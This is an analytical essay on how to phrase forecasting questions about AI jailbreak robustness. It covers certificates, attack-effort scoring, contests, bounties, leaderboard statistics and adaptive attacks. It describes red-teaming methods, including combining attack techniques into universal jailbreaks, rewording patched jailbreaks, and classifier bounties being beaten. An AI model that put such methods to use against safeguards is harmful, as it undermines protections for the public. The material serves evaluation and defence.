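Tests can't show that no attack works, but for small changes to an input, a mathematical proof sometimes can. A robustness certificate for an image $x$ is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In words, no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less alters the classifier's answer. This claim covers far more images than anyone could test, but it can be proved because a short formula describes the whole set of allowed images.

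One way to obtain certificates is randomised smoothing, which *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes as workable for large networks. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and answers with the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the original moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a few of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, no change smaller than

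$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of the votes, $R$ is about 1.16, if colour values run from 0 to 1 and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. Turning one black pixel white is a change of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so this certificate doesn't cover even that. (The classifier may still get the altered picture right, but nobody has proved that it will.) The defender also has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

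Song and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits on inputs outside the bound. Its certificates covered 94.2% of the test images for changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a generative model to draw new digits instead of altering existing ones, and searched for drawings that the classifier misclassified. They collected a thousand for each of the ten digits and showed each drawing to five people. In 88.8% of cases, the majority saw the intended digit, which confirmed that the classifier was wrong. The sample contained only drawings that the classifier had misclassified, so 88.8% isn't its error rate.

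Song and colleagues note that this doesn't break the certified defence, whose guarantee doesn't cover new drawings. A question about certified accuracy and a question about all legible digits could therefore correctly resolve in opposite ways for the same classifier on the same day.

Nobody can extend the proof to all legible digits, because no formula describes the set $O$ of images that people recognise. If there were such a formula for each digit, together they would be a perfect classifier, and no defence would be needed. For language models, according to the survey, certificates suit single components, such as the part that processes images, but certifying how a whole system follows instructions remains challenging.

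### Attacks that the defender didn't expect

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how much a defence against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained image classifiers on attacked pictures, a standard defence called adversarial training, and then tested them with six attacks that the training had not included. Their test suite, ImageNet-UA, contains attacks that simulate fog or snow, warp the image, overlay a pattern, exploit JPEG compression or make large changes to a few pixels. In each case a program searches for the most damaging version, such as the placement of fog that most misleads the classifier.

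For each attack $A$, they calculated a score over six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \text{accuracy of this model under } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_k \text{best accuracy from training against } A \text{ itself}}$$

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models that were able to practise on that attack. The table shows what happened when the training used bounded changes to every pixel, the kind of attack in Steinhardt's CIFAR-10 question:

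| Largest change per pixel in training (of 255) | Accuracy on clean images | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some of the protection carries over to the unforeseen attacks, on which every trained model does better than the untrained one. But from 4 to 16, the score on the familiar attack rises by 17 points while the average on the others falls by almost 5. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models fit the familiar attack at the expense of the rest. Training against faint noise does not expose a model to changes such as fog that hides half a dog. Someone tracking only the score on the familiar attack would have seen steady progress and missed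 the decline on the others.

The six attacks don't cover every possible attack, and Kang and colleagues don't claim they do. An attack also stops being unforeseen once it is published. Kang and colleagues ask defenders not to train on these six, but the code is public and nobody can enforce the request. A question about unforeseen attacks should therefore require testers to keep some of their methods secret until the system is final.

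### Whether to keep the word

The case for dropping "unrestricted" is that every real test restricts the attacker. Product certifiers openly accept this. For example, FMV, the Swedish defence materiel agency, explains in its guidance that an evaluation against attackers of basic ability does not consider attacks that need moderate ability or more. Timm and colleagues find it hard to define how robust a model ought to be but much easier to set a minimum, which is that a model should withstand readily available attacks that have known defences. Using "unrestricted" in a headline when the criteria allow 500 hours of testing also breaks Metaculus' rule that a headline must not claim more than the criteria.

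Supporters of keeping the word "unrestricted" reply that criminals don't respect a researcher's limits. Song and colleagues argue that every input that fools a classifier without confusing people is a potential threat. Writers who drop the word may end up favouring whatever is easiest to measure. FAR.AI's minimum standard, for example, excludes dynamic attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the model and adapts to its replies, because running them on the full set of requests would cost too much. Yet Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test that found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol therefore left out some of the attacks most likely to produce one.

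A writer can satisfy both sides by keeping the idea of an unrestricted attacker without using the word "unrestricted". The question "Will professional testers, free to send any input, break this model within 500 hours?" allows any input, as a real attacker could send, and puts the time limit in the question itself. The resolution criteria then need a clause for each remaining limit.

### The attacker's clauses

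The figures in this sample wording are placeholders.

| Clause | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | "The attacker wants a correct and usable answer to any request on the sealed list." |
| Knowledge | "The attacker knows everything the developer has published, but has no confidential documents about the safeguards." |
| Access | "The attacker controls all text, images and files sent through the public programming interface, including the system prompt and earlier turns. The attacker cannot read or change the weights." |
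| Queries | "All testers together may send 200,000 requests." |
| Time | "Testers work 500 hours in total, within 60 days." |
| Money | "Testers may spend $50,000 on computing and model use, excluding wages." |
| Skill | "At least three testers have each found a break that the developer of a leading model has confirmed." |
| AI assistance | "Testers may use any AI system on public sale during the test. Its cost counts towards the money limit." |

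The clause on the attacker's skill can matter more than the number of attempts. FAR.AI had a program combine attack techniques at random and an experienced tester combine the same techniques by hand. Of the program's 1,000 combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500, 385 were universal jailbreaks of Grok and 231 of Gemini. The tester's success rate was about 12 times the program's on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. A clause that requires "1,000 attacks" without specifying who designs them could therefore describe a weak test or a strong one.

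"Expert" also needs a definition that someone can check. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a European standard for security evaluations that fixes the evaluators' time in advance and defines their skill levels and the work expected for each task. Confirmed past breaks are probably a better qualification for attacking chatbots than a degree or a job title, because the field is young.

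AI assistance makes the other limits on an attacker less definite. *Graph of Effort* (2025) rates how much work an attacker must do to use AI. The score is 0 if a ready-made tool can do the job, and it rises if the attacker has to find training data and build a model. As ready-made tools improve, 500 hours of work will achieve more in 2029 than in 2026. A question about how secure a system will be in 2029 should allow the tools of 2029, since criminals will have them too. A question that compares the two years should run the test twice in 2029, once with 2029 tools and once with 2026 tools, to separate the effect of better tools from changes in the defence.

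### Scoring the attacker's effort

Eight separate limits are awkward to compare. Someone might break the system after 700 hours with only $200 of computing, or in ten hours with a stolen design document. Evaluators of security products have a points system for such comparisons. The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing products such as smartcards, and their evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), rates the "attack potential" that an attack requires. The evaluator adds up points for five factors:

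| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7; the third and fourth months add 3 points each, the fifth and sixth add 2 each; anything longer scores 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
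| Opportunity to reach the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

An attack with 0 to 9 points requires basic potential, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more "beyond high". A product fails the strictest evaluation if any attack with 24 points or fewer succeeds.

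The manual works through an example in which users log in at unguarded terminals with a number of four to six digits. All the digits must differ, and runs such as 3456 are forbidden. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which allows $10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 = 5{,}040$ numbers. Removing the 14 forbidden runs leaves 5,026, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. A terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. At 60 guesses an hour, the attack takes about 42 hours. It scores 1 point for taking between a day and a week. It adds no points for expertise, equipment or knowledge, because a layman can do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so the total is 1. (The example also describes access to the terminals as "easy", which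 according to the table should add another point.) With a total of 1, the login fails every level of evaluation.

The form of the claim is the most useful part to carry over to AI. "No attack with fewer than 20 points succeeds" limits the attacker without specifying how the effort is divided between time, skill and inside knowledge. The point scale also shows how little a short test can establish. In a 60-day contest with public information, open access and standard equipment, an attack by even a team of experts in several fields scores at most $7 + 8 = 15$ points. A system that survives has withstood attacks at the lower end of "moderate", but the contest provides no direct evidence about harder attacks.

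The Common Criteria point values don't transfer well to chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's two times for finding a universal jailbreak, 10 minutes and more than 7 hours, both score 0 because they are under a day. If the testers used only public knowledge, ordinary access and standard equipment, both jailbreaks score 6 for expertise and 0 for everything else, so the scores don't reflect a fortyfold improvement. The Common Criteria manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for different technologies. A scale for chatbots would need steps for minutes and hours.

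Publication causes a bigger problem, because a jailbreak that took an expert two months scores 13, but once it is on a forum, a layman can paste it in within a minute, for a score of 0. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), smartcard evaluators separately rate the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it, then add the two scores. For a jailbreak, it is better to report both scores, because adding them would hide that repeating the attack takes almost no effort. The criteria should also state which score determines the resolution, and whether testers may start from attacks that others have published.

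The car industry uses a version of the same points system, with four ratings. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a security check in a car's electronics. The same attack on the same electronics received all four ratings, depending on whether somebody had already published the method and whether the attacker owned the car or had to tamper with someone else's unnoticed. Breier and Hou also cite earlier work on machine learning in automated driving, which concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort. A forecasting question can use a points total as a summary, but it should still specify the attacker's starting knowledge and access in words.

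Smartcards also differ in being hard to update. In a presentation comparing the scoring systems, GlobalPlatform (2026) points out that connected devices often receive regular patches and that remote attacks on them can spread on a catastrophic scale. A chatbot on a developer's servers is like a connected device in both respects, so its score can become outdated within a week.

### Model or product

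The developer's safeguards may be inside the model, around it or in the way the company runs its service. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the success of attacks varies with the system prompt and other factors, and that results from different benchmarks are hard to compare partly because they test different systems. The museum's chatbot may be a well-known model with a filter in front of it and a system prompt about opening hours. If an attack works on the model alone but fails against the website, only the product has withstood it. The product is usually the better system to specify, because it is what customers and criminals use.

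The same clause should specify the model's settings. FAR.AI tested most models at or near their highest level of reasoning, where a model spends more effort before it answers and is generally harder to jailbreak. It began with a medium level for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well in trials, and planned to retest any promising attack at the high level. It tested only plain chat, so its results don't cover the same models when they browse the web or run programs. If a question gives only a model's name, the resolver has to decide which reasoning level counts and whether the model can use tools.

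A model's name may not identify a single version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, concluded after outside criticism that the new version was too flattering, and restored an earlier one. The question writer can require a frozen version, which makes the test easy to interpret, but nobody will be using that version a few months later. Or the writer can let the developer repair the system during the test, as it would in real life. Suppose attackers need ten days to find each new break and the developer fixes it one day later. A frozen version fails on day ten, while the repaired product is open to attack for one day in every eleven, or about 9% of the time. That may be tolerable for a homework tutor but not for an assistant that can empty a bank account.

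If repairs are allowed, the criteria must not let a developer pass the retest by blocking only the exact wording of a reported attack. FAR.AI rewrote published jailbreaks before using them because it expected that developers had patched the originals but that the underlying techniques would often still work. The retest should therefore include reworded versions of the attack.

Account bans raise a similar choice. Suppose a jailbreak works once in a thousand tries and the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. An attacker with one account has a 2% chance of success, but an attacker with 100 accounts has an 86% chance. If the testers' accounts are exempt from bans, the test measures only the model and its filters. If they aren't, the criteria must state how many accounts each tester may open, or the result will depend mainly on how many they manage to open.

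Some products may pass a suspicious request to a weaker model. If the weaker model gives a harmful answer, the developer could argue that the system named in the forecast question never answered. This shouldn't matter if the question is about the product, since the product gave the customer the answer.

Open weights remove most of these choices. Users can easily switch off any filter that comes with the model, and nobody can ban them or repair their copies. Gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has had more than 3 million downloads a month. The only meaningful test is of the model itself, against attackers who are allowed to retrain it. *Open technical problems* concludes that resistance to tampering can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult, so the question should be about how much computing and data it takes to remove the safeguards. A single question about "AI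 systems" that covers both open and closed models will in practice be about the open ones, because they are much easier to break.

| Clause | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Model or product | "The system is the public chatbot as paying customers receive it, with all its filters and standing instructions, at the highest reasoning level on offer." |
| Frozen version | "The developer makes no change to the system during the 60 days. If it does, the test starts again, at most once." |
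| Repairs allowed (alternative) | "The developer may repair the system at any time. A break counts if the attack, or a rewording of it, still works 72 hours after the testers report it." |
| Account bans | "Each tester may open five accounts. The developer may ban them under its normal rules." |
| Fallback | "A reply counts whichever of the developer's models wrote it." |
| Weights | "If the public can download the weights before the test ends, testers may also alter them, using up to $10,000 of computing from the money limit." |

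### The usefulness floor

A chatbot that refuses everything would satisfy all of these clauses, so the criteria also need to set a minimum share of harmless requests that the system must handle properly. The 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest set a similar minimum for clean images.

The minimum accuracy required on clean images can decide which defence wins. In Kang and colleagues' results, the model with the best score on the familiar attack, 89.1, labelled only 74.5% of clean images correctly. A minimum of 80% would have excluded it, along with the models trained at 8 and 32, leaving a best score of 72.1. A writer who sets the minimum after seeing such results can choose the winner, so the criteria have to state it from the start.

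The floor needs a separate figure for legitimate questions in each subject that the attackers will target, because an overall average can hide a refusal to discuss one of those subjects. Suppose testers send the museum's chatbot 1,000 harmless requests, 20 of them about chemistry, such as how conservators clean bronze. If it refuses those 20 and answers the rest, it passes a 95% floor with a score of 98%. It would then withstand every attack that seeks help with chemical weapons, because it doesn't discuss chemistry. Each subject's figure has to be below 100%, because careful developers refuse some harmless requests on purpose, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's wide blocking margin.

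The test of usefulness must run on the same version and settings as the attacks. Otherwise a developer could give one group of testers a system that answers freely and the other a system that refuses nearly everything. The requests should stay secret until the test ends, and vague replies should count as failures, since "please consult a professional" helps the conservator no more than a refusal does. The criterion could read, "During the same 60 days, the same system must give correct and useful answers to at least 95% of 1,000 sealed everyday requests and at least 80% of 200 sealed legitimate requests in each attacked subject. If it misses either figure, it does not count as robust, whether or not anyone has broken it."

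## Turning the absence of a successful attack into a checkable event

After defining the break, the system and the attacker, a writer still needs an event that somebody can observe before the deadline. Four kinds of event can stand in for "no attack works". The figures in these sample clauses are placeholders.

| Substitute | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Surviving a contest | "At least three teams attack the system for 500 hours in total within 60 days, and the judges confirm no break." |
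| An unclaimed bounty | "The developer offers $100,000 for a universal jailbreak, keeps the offer open for 180 days, and nobody earns it." |
| A minimum cost or time to the first break | "The testers need more than 40 hours of work to find their first confirmed break." |
| A low success rate on a fixed test | "On version 1.0 of the named test, attacks succeed on fewer than 1% of requests." |

Each clause, like the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest, covers only the attacks people try, so its value depends on how much repeated failed attacks can prove.

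### What 1,500 failed attacks prove

FAR.AI's leaderboard test of July 2026 is a convenient example because Timm and colleagues describe it in detail. The test used 1,000 random and 500 expert-made combinations of 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques could form more than 100 million distinct attacks. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If it worked on at least half of a domain's eight, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests in that domain, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on at least 75% of the full set, and none of the 1,500 combinations did so against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

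Suppose that each combination is an independent attempt with the same probability $p$ of being a universal jailbreak. The probability that all 1,500 fail is $(1-p)^{1500}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.2%. A clean result therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. (A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.)

A rate below 0.2% can still be far too high. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of finding a break in 1,500 attempts is

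$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1500} \approx 0.14$$

This 14% is the test's detection power, the probability that it finds a break if one exists within the attack budget. Raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 attempts.

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean result should change a forecaster's mind. If $\pi$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to robustness before the test and $d$ is the detection power, then

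$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{no break found}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-d)}$$

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 30% probability that a system is robust, meaning that no break exists within the attack budget. If a test with 60% detection power finds no break, the forecaster should raise that probability to $0.3/0.58$, or about 52%. The same result should raise it to only 33% if the detection power is 14%, and to 81% if it is 90%. These figures assume that the testers never report a false break.

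The assumptions behind the 0.2% are less secure. FAR.AI's combinations all draw on the same 67 techniques, so if a developer has blocked one technique, the combinations that rely on it will tend to fail together. If the 1,500 combinations amount to only 150 independent attempts, the bound rises to 2%. The two groups of combinations also had different chances of success. Taken alone, the 1,000 random ones give a bound of 0.3% and the 500 expert ones give 0.6%. The 0.6% bound matters more because a serious attacker works more like the expert than like the program.

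Detection power is hard to know, but an organiser can estimate it by giving the testers some systems with breaks known only to the organiser. If the testers find six out of ten, the estimate is 60%. With so few systems, though, the true figure could be anywhere between 26% and 88%, so the forecaster who started at 30% could reasonably end up between 37% and 78%.

### Surviving a contest

A contest can provide the strongest evidence of the four, because skilled people attack the actual system, see how it responds and try something else. The organiser also knows how many hours they worked. A contest is usually the most expensive option, too. At an assumed $150 an hour, 500 hours of expert work cost $75,000, before computing, judges and prizes.

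Forecasters can't reliably predict the outcome from a model's general ability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute described a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. He reported that more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and that scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. He attributed large improvements in robustness to developers' deliberate investment in safeguards.

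A developer can influence the result of a contest by choosing inexperienced testers or by repeating the test. According to Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours. Repeated testing is good engineering, but it makes criteria easy to satisfy if they accept any round that finds no break. If a system can always be broken and each round has a 60% chance of finding a break, the chance that at least one of four rounds finds none is $1-0.6^4$, or 87%. The criteria should therefore specify in advance which round counts, or count a break in any round.

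Testers' incentives can also distort the result. A tester who finds a break may sell it or save it for a better-paid contest. Testers who earn only an hourly wage have no financial reason to look hard, while a single prize for the first break discourages anyone who thinks another team is ahead. Paying every team a wage, plus a prize to each team that finds a break, avoids most of these problems.

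### An unclaimed bounty

A bounty costs less than a contest because the developer pays only for success, though its staff must still check every claim. But if nobody claims the bounty, nobody knows how much work went into trying. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, and values her time at $100 an hour. The attempt costs her $10,000, so it makes financial sense only if the reward is above $100,000. An offer of $20,000 could go unclaimed for years because researchers expect to lose money by trying.

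Anthropic ran two bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, with opposite results. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic reported that nobody succeeded, though this early version also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 the company opened a less restrictive version to the public, and 339 people took part. Within about a week, four of them had passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The first result therefore did not show that the method would be secure in its more usable form.

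A developer can also keep a bounty unclaimed by rejecting claims or discouraging them. AI Frontiers describes inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that prevent publication, and developers with an incentive to play down the findings they receive. Some researchers may not report a jailbreak because searching for harmful output violates developers' usage policies and the usual legal protection for security researchers may not apply. A bounty clause therefore needs an outside judge, written permission to attack, and a public record of rejected claims. It should also require a minimum number of logged hours of attempted attacks, so that a system that hardly anyone has attacked doesn't pass.

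### The price of the first break

The first two clauses record only whether a system withstood attack. A minimum cost or time also gives a number when the system breaks, so it can be used to compare systems that all have weaknesses.

FAR.AI's headline prices are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That gave about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three. They calculated the cost as if three candidates had worked, which is roughly the highest expected number consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding none. The result was "more than $14,200".

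This figure is a lower bound set by the amount of testing. Twice as many failed attempts would have roughly doubled it without any change to the models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 figure in biology, where the random search found nothing either. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok 4.5 in biology.

It is also safer to treat the $14,200 figure as a bound on the average attacker's cost than on every attacker's. If attackers draw attacks at random and spend an average of $14,200 before succeeding, about one in ten will succeed within the first $1,500. A $14,200 search is also not large by the industry's standards. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI cites over 700,000 GPU-hours in its automated hunt for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about 50 times as much at an assumed $1 an hour.

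The formula used to calculate the cost of an attack can affect the result more than the choice of model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. Using the same experiment, an appendix to the full report gives $206 for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests before testing the promising ones thoroughly, and $954 for an attacker who tests every candidate thoroughly. The question "Will it cost more than $100 to break Grok in the cyber domain?" would resolve No under the first formula and Yes under the other two. The cost in dollars also depends on what the developer charges for access, so a developer could double the measured cost by doubling its fees.

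The UK AI Security Institute uses time instead, which Davies called a "pretty rough metric". The well-known rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models partly compares different kinds of work, since the 10-minute break used a public attack that his team already knew. The time also depends on the subject of the request. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to 5 hours. A clause on time should therefore state the subject and whether testers may begin with known attacks.

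Luck also affects a single measured time. If a team is equally likely to find a break in any hour of work, however long it has already been searching, a first break after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anything from 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, if two systems were equally hard to break, the second would still take at least four times as long as the first in one comparison out of five. It would take at least forty times as long only about 2% of the time, so the fortyfold gap between the institute's two models probably reflects a real difference. But a question about a twofold or threefold improvement would need the median time from several teams.

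Testing a cost or time clause takes little work when the system is weak, because the test can stop at the first break. Against a strong system, the testers must work until they reach the threshold, so the organiser should check that the budget covers this. If the threshold is 400 hours and the money runs out after 300 without a break, the result is "more than 300 hours" and nobody can resolve the question. The criteria should also state which hours count toward the threshold. Otherwise, a developer could lengthen the time to a break by answering slowly or repeatedly suspending the testers' accounts.

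### A low success rate on a fixed test

A fixed test runs a predetermined list of attacks and counts successes. It is usually the cheapest kind of test to repeat and always produces a number. Based on FAR.AI's published averages, its random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting wages or the work of preparing 360 harmful requests.

The choice of attacks can change which model ranks as more robust. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) tested eight open-weight models with 1,024 single-message attacks each. On average, 13% of these succeeded, compared with 64% of attacks that extended over several messages. Microsoft's Phi-4 resisted single-message attacks better than Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT, with a success rate of 6% compared with 15%, but it did worse in longer conversations, with 54% compared with 26%. (This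 Gemma model is very small, so some of its apparent resistance may be an inability to do what the attacker wants.) A jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons (2026) is developing covers only single-message attacks, so the headline of any question that relies on it should specify that limit.

Results from different tests are hard to reconcile. One edition of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, ranked Grok 4.7 High third with a score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 with 98.00. FAR.AI had broken the earlier Grok 4.5 for $58. The newer model may have better safeguards, or F5's attacks may be weaker than FAR.AI's, and we can't tell which from these results alone.

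The easiest way to cheat on a fixed test is to train the system on its attacks, but a developer may also do well without cheating because the judge misses successful attacks. FAR.AI checked its automatic judge against human labels on 600 replies and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. An attack counts as universal if the judge reports that it worked on 75% of requests. If those errors are spread evenly, the attack has to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The errors can't be spread completely evenly, since expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But some of the clean results in biology may be due to the judge missing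 jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the judge missed some jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect the ranking of the models because the judge's error rates were similar across them. That is fair for Grok and Gemini. But their sample of 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no confirmed jailbreaks, so it can't show how many the judge would miss on the strongest systems. Human labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 replies as jailbreaks, but a second, blind review reversed all five. If a single jailbreak had been enough to resolve a forecasting question, the resolution would have depended on that second review.

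In addition to its test, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires developers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with the most dangerous requests. That is a sensible policy, but forecasters could disagree about what counts as "reasonable", "readily" and "reliably". A question should instead resolve on the test's count of universal jailbreaks, under version 1.0 of the standard.

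A score also goes out of date when the safeguards change. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. On 7 August, about three weeks after FAR.AI's test, Anthropic announced an update that reduced these diversions by about 85%. The July biology result therefore applies to a version that answered very few biology queries itself. The updated version may be just as hard to break, but confirming that would require a new test.

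### Predicting failures too rare to test for

Counting only successful and failed attacks discards information, because a model may have been much closer to answering some of the unsuccessful prompts than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict model failures that a small test will probably not contain.

They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reply to it shows the forbidden behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses might have an elicitation probability of one in a million. They then rank the prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. In their experiments, the highest values approximately followed the rule

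$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in a test and use the formula to predict $Q(n)$ for a much larger number of prompts.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ has multiplied $-\log Q(n)$ by two-thirds. If the pattern continues:

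| Rarity of the prompt | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Prediction |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Prediction |

A test that sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found no successful attack. But an attacker with 100,000 prompts could expect one of them to work about once in 60 tries, and sending that prompt 180 times would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

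To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them, usually measuring the probability of one specific harmful reply. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they make a system look safer than it is.

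The method needs either access to the model's internal probabilities or an enormous number of replies, since nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance from a few thousand. It also depends heavily on ten data points, and it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. It is therefore good for forecasting whether a fixed test will still produce no successful attacks when someone runs a hundred times as many prompts, but it would be a poor way to settle a question about determined attackers.

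### Attackers who learn from failure

All these calculations treat every attempt as equally likely to succeed. A real attacker reads the refusal, guesses which safeguard caused it and changes the next attempt, so the probability of success rises over time. Suppose it begins at one in 10,000 and doubles after every 100 failures. The attacker then has a 72% chance of finding a break within 700 attempts, compared with 7% if the probability stayed constant. The rule of three bounds the success rate of the attempts that the testers made, and it doesn't apply to attempts that an attacker designs after seeing earlier ones fail.

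*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, examined 12 defences for language models in this way. According to a summary by Chang and colleagues, fixed attacks often had success rates near 0%, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A forecaster who knows only that a defence has passed a fixed test should probably expect it to fail an adapted one. The rate could differ for large commercial products, where an attacker has to get past several layers of safeguards.

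The evidence on commercial products is less clear. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 fixed combinations against the same model and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in the meantime, but the institute could not verify the final version. Either the repairs worked or FAR.AI's test missed a weakness that people could find within hours. A criterion based on the fixed test would have resolved in OpenAI's favour whichever explanation is right.

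### When a clean result should count

The formula for Bayes' rule can be turned round to find out how good a test has to be. If a forecaster starts at $\pi$ and wants a clean result to justify a probability of at least $q$, the detection power must satisfy

$$1-d \le \frac{\pi\,(1-q)}{(1-\pi)\,q}$$

If a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that no successful attack exists, a search that finds none justifies raising it to 80% only if the search had at least an 89% chance of finding an existing attack. Raising it to 95% requires about a 98% chance.

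The minimum effort attackers need depends on how long a break takes to find and how likely the test should be to find it. If testers need $m$ hours on average to find a break and are equally likely to find it in any hour, they will find it within $T$ hours with probability $1-e^{-T/m}$. An 89% chance requires about $2.2m$ hours. A 500-hour contest can therefore support a claim about breaks that take up to roughly 225 hours to find on average, but it has only a 39% chance of finding a break that takes 1,000 hours on average.

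Adding separate teams can raise the power more than giving extra hours to one team that has run out of ideas. If three teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding a break, there is a 94% chance that at least one will find it. Their chances won't be independent if they all start with the same toolkit. On Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI's expert and its random program drew on the same techniques and had most success in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The teams should therefore come from different organisations and choose their own methods.

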